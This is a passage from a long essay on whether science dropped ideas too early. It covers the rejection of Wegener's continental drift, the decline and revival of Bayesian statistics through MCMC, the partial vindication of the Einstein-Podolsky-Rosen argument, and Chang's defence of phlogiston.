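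Some accounts blame the rejection on Wegener's status instead. The US Geological Survey (USGS) says that leading geologists saw him as a "mere meteorologist and outsider". The physicist James Trefil disagrees, saying that Wegener was a leader of German science and directed a major research institution. That seems too generous, since the title page of his book's 1920 edition lists him as a department head at the German Naval Observatory and a lecturer at Hamburg. But he was not a crank. Oreskes notes that *Nature* gave him a full-page obituary after his death in 1930, and that by the late 1920s geologists associated drift as much with Joly and Holmes as with him.

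Trefil argues that scientists in the 1930s and 1940s were "quite right to reject continental drift", mainly because they read the evidence correctly. Geologists thought Wegener had misidentified some rocks, including supposed glacial deposits. With so many formations on each side of the Atlantic, a few were bound to match. Sunken land bridges could explain the fossils, and the continents might have moved only when the planet was young and molten. The error in the Greenland measurements was larger than the movement they were supposed to show.

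The point about Greenland is correct, and the one about chance matches is reasonable. The appeal to land bridges is weaker, because anyone who accepted isostasy had to explain how the bridges sank. Trefil also calls a mechanism "conspicuously missing", which was true of Wegener's theory but not of the wider debate once Holmes had proposed one.

### Putting a number on the evidence

Fano and Macchia, in *Robustness and The Rejection of Wegener's Continental Drift in the Thirties*, try to determine whether the rejection was reasonable using Bayes' theorem. For each piece of evidence, they estimate how many times more probable it is if drift is true than if it is false, and multiply the odds on drift by that ratio. They start with a probability of 0.05, or odds of 1 to 19, because the theory was so speculative. Climates, fossils and rock formations each multiply the odds by 9, and the coastlines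 by 2.25. The lack of direct evidence of movement divides them by 9, and the American gravity data multiply them by 0.44. Together, these factors multiply the odds by 81, giving odds of 81 to 19, or a probability of 0.81. They conclude that scientists in the 1930s should at least have pursued the theory.

This calculation assumes that climates, fossils and rocks are independent evidence. If Wegener had picked favourable examples from the literature, as his critics complained, the same bias would affect all three. Counting them as one piece of evidence reduces the overall factor to 1 and leaves the probability at 0.05. Counting them as two raises it to 0.32. The individual ratios are also guesses by people who know that drift was later vindicated. So the calculation can't show that geologists should have believed in drift. But even a one-in-twenty chance would have justified some research,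 given how much the theory might have explained and how weak its main rival was.

### New York, 1926

Historians often treat a meeting of the American Association of Petroleum Geologists, held in New York on 15 November 1926, as the moment when American geologists turned against Wegener. Wegener did not attend, but someone read out an abstract for him. Newman (1995) argues in *American Intransigence* that the meeting hardly mattered, because Americans had already discussed drift extensively and the book that followed had far more influence. Newman also doubts that the book, *Theory of continental drift* (1928) by van Waterschoot van der Gracht, Willis, Chamberlin and others, contained exactly what people had said in New York.

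Contributors to the 1928 symposium volume on continental drift disagreed about the idea. Joly and the Dutch geologist Willem van Waterschoot van der Gracht were sympathetic to moving continents, and Chester Longwell of Yale had written in 1926 that drift promised to solve "certain troublesome enigmas". In *The Hypothesis of Continental Displacement* (1928), Schuchert, who opposed drift, tried fitting the Americas against Europe and Africa and found gaps of up to 1,500 miles.

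In Newman's account, the final blow came in 1932, when Charles Schuchert and Bailey Willis published coordinated articles in the *Bulletin* of the Geological Society of America. Instead of sunken continents, they proposed narrow strips of land, like the isthmus of Panama, that had risen and later subsided. This required much less rock to sink, and Panama showed that such links exist. Oreskes objects that the only evidence for the vanished links was the fossils they were meant to explain. Many American geologists accepted them anyway. Krill's *Fixists vs. Mobilists in the Geology Contest of the Century, 1844-1969* (2011) adds that the leading textbooks, one of which Schuchert co-wrote, taught students that the continents were fixed.

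Newman's version seems more likely. A single meeting with speakers on both sides was unlikely to end discussion of drift, whereas an alternative explanation of the fossils gave geologists a reason to stop thinking about it.

### Those who carried on

Elsewhere the question stayed open. Frankel's *The Continental Drift Controversy* describes a favourable reception in India and South America and a mixed one in Britain and Ireland. In South Africa, Alexander du Toit had strong reasons to take drift seriously, since the rocks he knew best were among those Wegener had matched with South America. He went there to compare them himself and published the results in 1927. His *Our Wandering Continents* (1937) brought together the geological evidence from across the southern hemisphere but had little effect in the United States.

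Holmes argued that radioactive heat makes the mantle circulate very slowly. Hot rock rises, spreads sideways and carries the continents along "in conveyor-like fashion", as Oreskes puts it, then sinks where the ocean is deepest. He answered Jeffreys by pointing out that a material can be rigid when an earthquake shakes it for a few seconds and still flow under pressure that lasts for millions of years. The rise of Scandinavia supported him because it showed that the rock below does flow, at least vertically. Holmes was modest about his theory, warning in his 1944 textbook that ideas invented to fit the requirements had no scientific value until independent evidence supported them.

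Drift therefore passes test (a) in North America, but only barely, because it never had many followers there. It fails the test in South Africa, where geologists never stopped working on it.

### What changed minds

British physicists reopened the question in the 1950s by studying the magnetism of rocks. When lava cools, its iron-bearing minerals become magnetized in the direction of the Earth's magnetic field and keep that direction. Averaged over thousands of years, the field is horizontal at the equator and vertical at the poles. In between, its angle to the horizontal, I, is related to the latitude, λ, by tan I = 2 tan λ. A lava flow whose magnetism dips at 49 degrees must have formed about 30 degrees from the equator, wherever it is now.

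Patrick Blackett's group at Imperial College and Keith Runcorn's at Cambridge, later Newcastle, found that many rocks had moved relative to the magnetic poles. At first most of the researchers thought that the poles had wandered, not the continents. If only the poles had moved, rocks of the same age would point to the same ancient pole on every continent. By the late 1950s, results from India and Australia showed that they pointed to different poles, so the continents must have moved relative to one another.

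These results encouraged Harry Hess of Princeton to revive Holmes's idea of currents in the mantle. In 1962 he proposed that new ocean floor forms at ridges along the middle of the oceans, moves outwards on both sides and sinks at deep trenches. Robert Dietz named the process seafloor spreading. The idea removed one of the worst difficulties in Wegener's theory, which had required the continents to plough through the ocean floor.

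Geophysicists had also learned that the Earth's magnetic field reverses from time to time, swapping north and south. In 1963 Fred Vine and Drummond Matthews of Cambridge reasoned that if seafloor spreading creates new floor at a ridge while the field reverses, the floor should carry parallel stripes of normal and reversed magnetism, in the same order on each side. Lawrence Morley in Canada had the same idea, but two journals rejected his paper. The width of a stripe is the time between reversals multiplied by the spreading speed. The last reversal was about 780,000 years ago, so at 2 centimetres a year the central stripe should extend about 16 kilometres on either side of the ridge.

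Eos (2016) describes how the confirmation came in 1966. Allan Cox, Richard Doell and Brent Dalrymple had dated the recent reversals from lava on land, and Neil Opdyke's group found the same sequence in cores of ocean sediment. Walter Pitman and James Heirtzler analysed magnetic measurements taken from the research ship *Eltanin* across a ridge in the South Pacific. The stripes on the two sides mirrored each other back through more than ten million years, and a model with the floor spreading at a few centimetres a year reproduced them. Vine and Matthews had predicted this pattern, which nobody would have expected if the ocean floor stood still. In 1967 and 1968 Dan McKenzie, Robert Parker and Jason Morgan described the Earth's whole surface as a set of rigid moving plates, which became the theory of plate tectonics.

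Pellegrini (2019), in *Styles of Thought on the Continental Drift Debate*, doubts that evidence alone decided the debate. Jeffreys and others still opposed drift at a Royal Society meeting in 1964, and one critic published 74 objections in 1972. Pellegrini cites a survey of American geologists in which 22 per cent said they had accepted drift before 1961, compared with about 87 per cent by 1977. Recent converts knew the new literature no better than the remaining opponents did, and Pellegrini attributes the shift partly to a general preference for theories of change and to new people in university posts. But the same survey found that those who knew the modern evidence well had accepted drift before 1970. The evidence seems to have persuaded the specialists, and most others seem to have followed them, as people usually do outside their own speciality.

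### What people could have known

The evidence falls into two groups, depending on whether geologists could have used it in Wegener's time.

| Evidence | Available | Reason to expect more work to succeed? |
|---|---|---|
| Fit of the coastlines | By 1912 | Slight, since it might be chance |
| Fossils, combined with isostasy | By 1912 | Strong, since sunken continents were physically implausible |
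| Rock formations | By 1912, better from 1927 | Moderate |
| Ancient climates | By 1912 | Strong, if the glacial deposits were genuine |
| Speed of Greenland | Not until satellite-era instruments | None; the old measurements misled Wegener |
| Currents in the mantle | From about 1930 | Moderate, as an answer to the objection from physics |
| Rock magnetism | 1950s | Strong, and partly foreseeable |
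| Magnetic stripes | 1963–1966 | Decisive, but not foreseeable in 1926 |

A geologist in 1926 could reasonably have disbelieved Wegener. The forces he proposed were far too weak to move continents, and his decisive test was failing. Matching rock formations on different continents were suggestive at best, and remained so for decades. According to *Geology along the North Atlantic*, a conference in August 1967 concluded that the matches across the North Atlantic mostly supported drift but did not prove it.

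Dropping the subject was harder to justify. The old theory of how mountains formed had failed, the idea of sunken continents conflicted with isostasy, and drift offered a solution to both problems. By the late 1930s, with du Toit's and Holmes's work in print, American geologists had enough reason to keep some research going, so drift passes test (d) in the United States.

It is less clear what that research could have achieved. Finding the stripes required magnetometers that ships could tow and years of ocean surveys. The magnetometers grew out of wartime submarine detection, and the US Office of Naval Research paid for the surveys because the Navy needed them. Geologists who believed in drift could not have obtained either in 1930. The missed opportunity was more likely in rock magnetism, which the Swiss geophysicist Paul-Louis Mercanton suggested in 1926 could be used to test drift. Blackett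 built his sensitive magnetometer a quarter of a century later, to test an unrelated theory about why the Earth is magnetic. If more people had cared whether Wegener was right, someone might have built a suitable instrument in the 1930s.

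## Bayesian statistics and what counts as vindication

Evidence could settle whether continents move, but a statistical method is not true or false in that way. Nobody disputes Bayes's theorem itself, which follows in a couple of lines from the definition of probability. Statisticians argued about whether scientists should use it to draw conclusions from data, and by the 1940s most of them thought not. Vindication could mean that people now accept the method as correct, that many people use it, or that it has displaced its rival, and Bayesian statistics does well on only one of these standards.

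### The theorem and the prior

Bayes's theorem gives the probability of a hypothesis H once evidence E is in:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

P(H), the "prior", is the probability of H before the evidence. P(E | H) is the probability of the evidence if H is true, and P(E) is the overall probability of the evidence. The result, P(H | E), is the "posterior".

Suppose that companies test 1,000 new drugs, of which 100 work. The trials give a positive result for 80 per cent of the drugs that work and for 2.5 per cent of those that don't. So 80 good drugs pass, along with about 22 useless ones, and a drug that passes has a 78 per cent chance of working. That chance would fall to 24 per cent if only 10 of the 1,000 drugs worked, and rise to 97 per cent if 500 did.

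The prior matters a great deal in this example, and it is a known frequency. Usually no such frequency is available. Hubble's constant, which measures how fast the universe is expanding, has a single value, so nobody can count how often it takes others. Subjective Bayesians let the prior express a person's degree of belief, so two people can draw different conclusions from the same data. Objective Bayesians look for a rule that gives the right prior for someone who knows nothing, and the obvious rule is to treat all values as equally probable.

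That rule can give contradictory answers. For example, a factory might make cubes with sides of up to one metre. If all side lengths are equally probable, a cube has a one-in-two chance of having sides shorter than 50 centimetres. If all volumes are equally probable, the chance is one in eight, because a cube with 50-centimetre sides has an eighth of the largest volume. Someone who knows nothing else about the factory has no reason to prefer either answer.

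### From Laplace to Fisher

Thomas Bayes, an English minister, solved a special case of the problem, and his friend Richard Price published the solution in 1763, after Bayes's death. Pierre-Simon Laplace reached the idea independently in 1774 and developed it into a general method. Later writers called the method inverse probability because it works backwards from effects to causes. Laplace gave all values of the unknown quantity equal prior probability. On that assumption, if something has happened on all n occasions so far, the probability that it will happen next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Critics have long ridiculed the use of this formula to calculate the probability that the sun will rise tomorrow.

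*When Did Bayesian Inference Become “Bayesian”?* (Fienberg, 2006) reports that around 1840 at least six authors, apparently working independently, distinguished the probabilities of things from the probabilities of our beliefs about them. George Boole, John Venn and others later argued that inverse probability did not fit the first kind, and they attacked the practice of assuming equal priors. Despite these objections, working scientists kept using inverse probability for the rest of the century because nobody had offered them a systematic alternative.

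Ronald Fisher offered one. He had learned inverse probability as a student at Cambridge and moved away from it over the following decade. In 1922 he proposed estimating an unknown quantity by the value that makes the observed data most probable, which requires no prior. His 1925 handbook taught researchers to test a result by calculating how often chance alone would produce one at least as extreme. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson then developed hypothesis tests and confidence intervals, which limit how often users will be wrong in the long run. Statisticians now call this approach frequentist. In the drug example, a frequentist makes sure that only 2.5 per cent of useless drugs pass, but doesn't assign a probability that a particular drug works.

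Inverse probability survived decades of philosophical criticism and lost its followers only when a practical rival appeared. *The anti-Bayesian moment and its passing* (Gelman and Robert, 2012) suggests that military work in the Second World War then gave statisticians more confidence in the rival methods. In a well-known 1950 textbook, the mathematician William Feller called Bayesian arguments dangerous in routine practice and wrote that the modern theory "may be not only defended but also applied".

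Gelman and Robert (2010) reply in *Not only defended but also applied* that Alan Turing and others had already applied Bayesian methods to wartime codebreaking. But Feller could hardly have known that, because the codebreaking stayed secret until the 1970s. Their better criticism is that frequentist methods had solved a number of standard problems by 1950, and Feller took it for granted that they would solve the rest.

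### Where the approach survived

Harold Jeffreys, the geophysicist who had calculated that tides could not move continents, was on the unpopular side in statistics. He argued with Fisher in print in the early 1930s and defended inverse probability in his *Theory of Probability* (1939). Dennis Lindley, who became a leading Bayesian, recalled that about six people attended Jeffreys's lectures after the war.

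Turing's codebreakers added up the weight of evidence for a hypothesis as each piece arrived. His assistant Jack Good asked him whether this wasn't really Bayes's theorem, and Turing answered, "I suppose so." Good set out the ideas in a 1950 book but could not tell readers where they had been used.

Insurers had a practical reason to combine old information with new. A small firm with no accidents in its first year can still have one later, so actuaries based its premium on a weighted average of its own record and its industry's, giving the firm's record more weight as more years of data came in. In 1950 the actuary Arthur Bailey connected this practice with Laplace's version of Bayes's theorem.

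The theoretical revival came mainly from Leonard Savage at the University of Chicago. His 1954 book derived personal probabilities from axioms about rational choice. Savage was not yet a Bayesian, and in the second half of the book he tried to justify Fisher's methods from the same axioms, which he later recognised as futile. Robert Schlaifer, a historian whom Harvard Business School had asked to teach statistics, read the standard works and found they did not explain how a businessman should decide under uncertainty. He then worked out a Bayesian theory of decisions without having read Savage. Lindley later built up a strongly Bayesian department at University College London.

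Historians disagree about how completely Bayesian statistics fell out of favor. Sharon McGrayne's popular history, *The Theory That Would Not Die*, describes a method in disgrace. In its opening, reproduced in *A History of Bayes' Theorem*, McGrayne writes that many supporters "had to conceal their use of Bayes' rule" and that the stigma lasted until the twenty-first century. Fienberg, whose 2013 comment on the subject is titled "Bayesian Ideas Reemerged in the 1950s", describes a minority that never disappeared and that grew quickly from that decade, although frequentists dominated American statistics departments for several more decades.

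Fienberg's version fits the record better. In one of McGrayne's own examples, Frederick Mosteller and David Wallace used Bayes's theorem to determine whether Alexander Hamilton or James Madison had written the disputed *Federalist* papers. They published this work openly in 1963 and 1964. Some users kept quiet, but often for unrelated reasons. John Tukey's team forecast American elections for the television network NBC from 1962 with methods that were Bayesian in structure, and Tukey would not let its members publish because the techniques belonged to NBC's parent company. McGrayne is right that the approach had a poor reputation, and Gelman and Robert agree that it was outside the American mainstream in 1950 and still was in 1970.

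Bayesian statistics therefore passes test (a) for roughly the 1930s to the 1950s, when most statisticians had abandoned it and the question of how to reason from data to hypotheses was still open.

### How the calculations became possible

The hardest part of Bayes's theorem to compute is P(E), the overall probability of the evidence, because it requires a sum over every possible combination of the unknown quantities. If each unknown has 20 possible values, six unknowns give 64 million combinations and 20 unknowns give about 10²⁶. Before 1990, Bayesians chose priors that kept the algebra simple or used numerical approximations. *From EM to Data Augmentation* (Tanner and Wong, 2010) says that a leading group reported success in 1985 with up to six unknowns.

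Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) avoids the sum. The computer starts from any set of values for the unknowns and repeats these steps:

1. Propose a small random change to the values.
2. Calculate the ratio, r, of the posterior probability of the new values to that of the old ones. P(E) is the same for both, so it cancels out.
3. Move to the new values if r is at least 1. Otherwise move with probability r, and stay put if not.

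In the long run, the computer spends time at each set of values in proportion to its posterior probability. A statistician finds the probability that a drug is beneficial by calculating the share of steps at which its effect was above zero.

Physicists at Los Alamos published this algorithm in 1953 to simulate particles. A later variant, the Gibbs sampler, redraws one unknown at a time while holding the others fixed. In 1990 Alan Gelfand and Adrian Smith showed that it worked on ordinary statistical problems. One of their models could describe pupils' test scores in many schools, where each school has its own average and the averages vary around an overall mean. All of these quantities are unknown, and nobody could solve the integrals for the posterior. But it is easy to draw plausible school averages if you know the overall mean and the amount of variation, and to draw those two quantities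 if you know the averages. The computer alternates between these steps thousands of times.

Robert and Casella (2008) recall problems that "cracked open like eggs" in *A Short History of Markov Chain Monte Carlo*. By 1991 the program BUGS was making the method available to people who could not have written the algorithm themselves.

The reason this took 37 years is less obvious. Robert and Casella attribute the delay partly to weak computers, since the Los Alamos machine had needed four to five hours for fewer than a hundred rounds. They add that everything necessary was in place by the mid-1980s. Tanner and Wong doubt that computing power was the main obstacle. By 1987 American university statisticians could run jobs overnight on departmental machines at almost no cost, yet leading Bayesians still recommended the older approximations, and one published a paper called "Monte Carlo is fundamentally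 unsound". Tanner and Wong think statisticians had not seen how a technique for huge numbers of identical particles could fit their own problems. The solution was to add unobserved quantities that made each step easy.

Tanner and Wong had published that solution in 1987, so they have an interest in stressing it, but the dates support them. Computing power was an enabling condition for Bayesian statistics, as it was for neural networks, and more Bayesians would not have made computers arrive sooner. But they might have made the connection with physics sooner. W. K. Hastings had described a general form of the algorithm in a statistics journal in 1970. With more Bayesians, one of them might have used it by about 1980, so the case modestly passes test (c).

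On test (d), statisticians in the 1930s had little reason to expect any of this, and they were right to take up methods that worked. By the mid-1960s the case for Bayesian methods was better, because they had produced published results on the *Federalist* papers and had a long record in insurance. Enthusiasts still expected change too soon. A former student recalls, in a comment on Andrew Gelman's *The rise and fall of Bayesian statistics* (2025), that the psychologist Ward Edwards told a class in 1966–67 to ignore their statistics course because Bayesian methods would soon change everything.

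### Whether anyone answered the objections

MCMC made Bayesian methods usable but did not show where priors should come from. In *Mayo Commentary on Gelman & Robert* (2012), the philosopher Deborah Mayo accepts that Bayesian methods are everywhere but denies that their success supports the philosophy traditionally attached to them.

Some prominent Bayesians agree. Although Lindley's *The Philosophy of Statistics* (2000) had argued that statistical inference rests on probability alone, Gelman and Cosma Shalizi's *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* (2010) rejects most of the standard view, in which scientists start with beliefs and update them. It treats the prior as one more assumption in a model, to be checked against data and changed if the model predicts badly. Mayo welcomes this but points out that when a model fails such a check, it is hard to tell whether the prior or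 another part of the model caused the failure. She also notes that many applied Bayesians use conventional priors, chosen to affect the results as little as possible rather than to express anyone's belief. The statistician David Cox asked how to interpret the posterior in that case.

The best defence of priors is that frequentists make doubtful assumptions too. Gelman and Robert say that the real mistake in the sunrise calculation, which a frequentist could also make, is to treat sunrises as independent events with a constant probability, like spins of a roulette wheel. This is a fair point, but the two kinds of assumption are not equally easy to check. As another reader of Gelman's 2025 post observes, 500 observations provide plenty of information about whether the model of the data is right and almost none about the prior.

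The old objection to equal priors persists. Bayesians have proposed many rules for expressing ignorance, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) now warns drug companies that none is universally preferred. It adds that a prior that looks neutral about one quantity may not be neutral about another calculated from it, which is the problem with the cubes.

### Bayesian methods in 2025 and 2026

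That warning comes from the FDA's January 2026 draft guidance, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products*. It covers trials in which a Bayesian calculation is the main evidence that a drug works. *FDA signals long-awaited embrace of Bayesian methods in drug and biologic trials*, from the law firm Hogan Lovells, calls the guidance the agency's clearest endorsement of Bayesian methods so far and notes that they have had a limited role in pivotal drug trials.

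Under the draft, a company can define success as Pr(d > a) > c, where d is the size of the drug's effect, a is the smallest effect that counts as a benefit, and c is the required probability. It can choose c so that a useless drug would pass no more than 2.5 per cent of the time, the usual frequentist limit. If the FDA agrees that the prior accurately sums up the existing evidence, the company can instead use the posterior directly, reading a 98 per cent probability that the drug works as a 2 per cent probability that it doesn't.

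The FDA had already accepted this kind of reasoning in individual cases. In 2022 it approved Rebyota, a treatment that prevents a recurring gut infection, after a trial whose main analysis formally included data from an earlier, smaller one. FDA officials expect Bayesian methods to be especially useful for rare diseases and for children, where there are few patients to study. *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* (Ji, 2026) emphasises that, to use these methods, companies have to justify their priors and show in advance how the trial is likely to perform.

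Estimates of how widely Bayesian methods are used are impressions rather than counts. Mayo wrote in 2012 that it was not far wrong to call most statistical applications Bayesian. Gelman thinks there is more Bayesian work than ever, but that its share of statistics and machine learning has fallen since a peak around 2010 because the whole field has grown so much. Gelman's estimate is more believable, since he is a well-known Bayesian with no obvious reason to understate the method's popularity.

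### Three standards of vindication

The three historical cases give different results on the three standards:

| Standard | Continental drift | Neural networks | Bayesian statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted as correct | Yes, within plate tectonics | Does not apply to a method | The theorem always was; the philosophy is still disputed |
| Widely used | Yes, as the basis of modern geology | Yes, since about 2012 | Yes, since the 1990s |
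| Displaced its rival | Yes | Largely, within AI | No |

Requiring a method to displace its rival before it counts as vindicated is too strict, because two methods can each be better for different jobs. Gelman and Robert suggest that frequentist methods suit cleanly designed studies that end in a decision to accept or reject, while Bayesian methods do best at prediction. Many statisticians use both.

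Wide use alone is too lenient a test of vindication, because methods can spread by fashion. People must also use the method because it works. Bayesian statistics meets this condition, since after 1990 it gave good answers to problems that had defeated Bayesians for decades. This vindicates it as a set of tools. Savage and Lindley also thought it was the only coherent way to reason from evidence, a claim most statisticians still don't accept.

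## Partial vindication and the rewriting of history

Many revived ideas, like Bayesian statistics, come back only in part. Test (b), whether the later success is the same idea, therefore rarely has a yes-or-no answer. The test is easier to apply to one part of an idea at a time.

### Five components

Most scientific ideas include a problem (the question the idea is meant to answer), a central claim (what supporters assert and critics deny), a mechanism (the supporters' account of how the thing works), a method (how they investigate or apply it) and predicted results (what they expect to observe or achieve). An idea is partially vindicated if some of these components are vindicated and others are not.

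| Component | Perceptrons | Wegener's drift | Inverse probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem | Kept: how machines can learn | Kept: why distant continents match | Kept: how to reason from data to causes |
| Central claim | Kept: networks of simple units can learn to perceive | Kept: the continents have moved apart | Partly: many statisticians give hypotheses probabilities, others refuse |
| Mechanism | Partly: errors still correct the weights, but in every layer | Dropped: the forces were far too weak | Partly: the theorem stands, equal priors are only one option |
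| Method | Kept: training on examples with known answers | Partly: magnetism supplied the decisive evidence | Mostly replaced: simulation took over from algebra |
| Predicted results | Partly: decades late, with far larger networks | Partly: Greenland moves, but about a thousand times more slowly | Partly: useful answers, but no universal method |

All three problems survived, but this is weak evidence that the abandoned ideas were right, because their rivals were working on the same problems. The proposed mechanisms did worst, and the critics had mostly been right about them. Minsky and Papert's theorems still hold, Jeffreys was right that tides cannot move continents, and nobody has successfully defended equal priors as a general rule. The mistake with perceptrons and continental drift was to abandon the central claim because the mechanism was faulty.

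### The Einstein-Podolsky-Rosen paper

In 1935 Albert Einstein, Boris Podolsky and Nathan Rosen argued that quantum mechanics is incomplete. They imagined two particles that interact and then fly apart with their positions and momenta still linked. Measuring either one for the first particle reveals its value for the second, without anyone touching the second particle. They concluded that the second particle must have both a definite position and a definite momentum. Quantum mechanics never assigns a particle both, so it must leave something out.

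Works in Progress' *Waking up science's sleeping beauties* (2023) presents the paper as a classic case of delayed recognition, because its citations took off only in the late 1980s. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Einstein-Podolsky-Rosen Argument in Quantum Theory* (2004), it quickly became central to the debate about what quantum theory means. For decades, though, nobody knew how to test it.

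In 1964 John Bell found a way. He considered theories with local hidden variables, in which each particle carries its answers with it and a measurement in one place cannot affect a distant particle. John Clauser and his colleagues put Bell's result into a form suited to experiments in 1969. Suppose that one detector can measure a photon in two ways, with answers A and A′, and a distant detector can measure its partner in two ways, with answers B and B′. Every answer is +1 or −1. For each pair of photons, define

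S = AB + AB′ + A′B − A′B′ = A(B + B′) + A′(B − B′)

B and B′ are either equal or opposite, so one bracket is 0 and the other is +2 or −2. S is therefore always +2 or −2, and its average over many pairs cannot exceed 2. Quantum mechanics predicts averages of up to 2√2, or about 2.83. Experimenters can make only one measurement on each photon, so they estimate the four terms from different pairs. In 1982 Alain Aspect's group in France obtained about 2.70.

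Citations of the Einstein-Podolsky-Rosen paper rose while experiments were ruling out the view that people took it to support. Einstein did not quite hold that view. The paper proposed no hidden variables, and in 1952 Einstein called David Bohm's hidden-variable theory "too cheap". *Contextuality, Locality, and the Interpretation of Bell Violations* (2026) cites a letter in which Einstein told Erwin Schrödinger that Podolsky had written the paper and that its essential point had been "buried by erudition".

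Einstein's later version is simpler. The choice of measurement on one particle changes the quantum description of the other. If that choice cannot change the distant particle's real state, then two different descriptions fit the same state, and neither can be complete. We therefore have to give up either the completeness of quantum mechanics or the independence of distant things. This dilemma remains, but Bell's result ruled out the solution Einstein preferred, because adding hidden variables does not restore independence. Bohm's theory reproduces the predictions of quantum mechanics only by letting distant particles influence each other instantly.

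Physicists still disagree about what the experiments show. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Einstein-Podolsky-Rosen Argument and the Bell Inequalities* reports that some read them as proof that nature is non-local, while others object. Schnabel (2026), in *Discovery of the Solution to the "Einstein-Podolsky-Rosen Paradox"*, calls the thought experiment entirely correct but says one of its assumptions is false.

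The problem therefore survived, and so did the method of studying separated pairs, which physicists now use in quantum cryptography. Experiments confirmed the correlations the paper described, but its central claim failed in the form that mattered most to Einstein. This was a partial vindication, though it would look like a plain success if judged by citation count.

### Chang's case for phlogiston

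For much of the eighteenth century, chemists explained fire by phlogiston, a substance they thought burning materials gave off. On this view, a metal that rusts also loses phlogiston and becomes a powder called a calx, which chemists now call an oxide. Heating the calx with charcoal restores the metal, and they explained this by supposing that charcoal is rich in phlogiston. From the 1770s Antoine Lavoisier argued that burning and rusting materials instead take up a gas from the air, which he named oxygen. By 1800 most chemists agreed with him.

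Hasok Chang, in *The Hidden History of Phlogiston* (2010), and in a 2012 book, *Is Water H2O?*, argues that chemists should have kept both theories. His argument has four premises:

1. The evidence of the 1780s and 1790s did not clearly favour Lavoisier's theory.
2. Many competent chemists saw this and held out against it.
3. The phlogiston theory contained insights that Lavoisier's lacked, which scientists later recovered as electrons and chemical energy.
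4. Scientists would have made those discoveries sooner if they had developed both theories.

Chang concludes that chemists dropped phlogiston too early, and that sciences in general do better with several competing systems.

**Whether the evidence was decisive.** In 1783 Joseph Priestley heated lead calx in hydrogen, which he took to be phlogiston. The gas disappeared and metallic lead formed, as he had predicted. Lavoisier replied that the hydrogen had combined with oxygen from the calx to make water. But Henry Cavendish could explain the water using phlogiston too, by treating hydrogen as water with added phlogiston and oxygen as water deprived of it. Lavoisier made serious mistakes as well. He thought that all acids contain oxygen, but hydrochloric acid does not. He also thought that the heat of a fire comes from oxygen gas, which releases a weightless fluid called caloric as it combines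 with the fuel, even though gunpowder burns without any gas from the air.

Kusch (2015), in *Scientific Pluralism and the Chemical Revolution*, grants for the sake of argument that such experiments did not settle the matter, but replies that chemists also had good reasons to trust one side's results. In the early 1790s, for example, German supporters of phlogiston claimed that fresh mercury calx gives off no oxygen when heated. In 1793 Sigismund Hermbstädt heated several samples, including some his opponents had sent him, in front of more than a dozen witnesses. Each time, the gas weighed as much as the calx had lost, and resistance soon faltered. This is a good reply, since a chemist who cannot repeat every experiment has to judge who is reliable. But chemists could trust Lavoisier's measurements without accepting his theory of heat.

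Chang lists more than twenty chemists who resisted Lavoisier, were undecided or attacked him on new grounds. Kusch points out that three of them had died by 1786, and that another, Claude-Louis Berthollet, was Lavoisier's closest ally. He also cites a count of French authors in which 45 had accepted Lavoisier's main ideas by 1789, 24 more did so during the 1790s, and only 6 continued to resist. Kusch is more convincing about how many chemists held out, at least for France. Chang himself says that most of the newer critics did not want phlogiston back.

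**Whether phlogiston anticipated later science.** Supporters of phlogiston said that metals are shiny and malleable because they all contain it. Lavoisier's chemistry could not explain why metals are alike, and physicists now explain their common properties by electrons that move freely through them. Phlogiston also explained some things that scientists now explain by energy. According to SHiPS Resource Center, the geologist James Hutton thought that plants use sunlight to make phlogiston, which animals and fires then release. Hutton's friend Joseph Black adopted Lavoisier's theory but complained that it "takes almost no notice of light".

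However, electrons and energy are different things. A *Polemic History Phlogiston Theory Electron Transfer Voltage* illustrates this with a formula in which the phlogiston transferred equals the number of electrons times a constant times the voltage, which is an amount of energy. When zinc reacts with a copper salt, each zinc atom loses two electrons at about 1.10 volts, releasing about 212 kilojoules per mole of zinc. With a silver salt, each zinc atom also loses two electrons, but at about 1.56 volts, releasing about 301 kilojoules per mole. The two reactions therefore transfer the same amount of phlogiston if it is electrons, but different amounts if it is energy.

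Many of phlogiston's supporters in the 1780s meant neither. Hricko (2016), in *How and How Not to Be Whiggish About 'Phlogiston'*, argues that the word sometimes referred to hydrogen, because we should identify what chemists were talking about by what they did in the laboratory. They could collect hydrogen but could not isolate electrons. Kusch adds that supporters never shared a single system. Chang's comparison with electrons relies on phlogiston being a weightless fluid, whereas Richard Kirwan, and Cavendish at one stage, identified it with a gas they could weigh.

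Following two later chemists, William Odling and Gilbert Lewis, Chang thinks that keeping phlogiston would have sped up the study of energy and electricity. He suggests that it might also have helped scientists discover radioactivity. Kusch objects that somebody would have had to pick the right version from a varied set of ideas. Martinus van Marum, the leading expert on links between phlogiston and electricity, decided in 1785 that Lavoisier's system suited his research better. Hricko (2017), in *Scientific Rationality*, also thinks the benefits unlikely, though he argues that chemists could reasonably have either kept phlogiston or dropped it.

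In *The Tory Interpretation of History*, Gordin (2014) objects more broadly that Chang can say chemists missed a route to the electron only because we now know that electrons exist. Historians call judging the past by the present "Whiggish". Gordin adds that Chang ignores what scientists might not have discovered if they had spent their time on phlogiston. The concept of entropy might have come later, and chemists might never have learned to identify elements by the light they emit.

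Gordin's complaint about hindsight is too broad, because every claim that people dropped an idea too early depends on what they later learned. His point about the drawbacks is stronger. Enabling conditions also count against Chang. Physicists identified the electron in 1897 using good vacuum pumps and high voltages, and they established the conservation of energy in the 1840s partly through careful measurements of heat and work. More chemists working on phlogiston would probably not have brought either discovery much closer. Chang has shown that chemists stopped asking some good questions, but the claim of premature abandonment fails test (c).

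### How precursors become founders

Most people who tell the history of a successful theory already accept it, so they tend to read it back into earlier work and leave out that work's mistakes. Lavoisier's table of simple substances begins with light and caloric, but many modern accounts mention only the elements that chemists still recognise. People on the losing side also distort history. In 1796 Priestley wrote that few scientific revolutions had been "so great, so sudden, and so general" as the one that defeated him, although Chang finds that the change was slower and messier.

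Gregor Mendel is the best-known precursor. In one of his pea experiments, the second generation had 5,474 round seeds and 1,850 wrinkled ones, a ratio of 2.96 to 1. *Johann Gregor Mendel* notes that several publications mentioned his paper before 1900, though their authors missed its main point. The usual story is still that he had discovered the laws of genetics and nobody noticed for 35 years, and Vyskot and Siroky (2022), in *Bicentennial of Gregor Johann Mendel's birth*, call the neglect unexplained.

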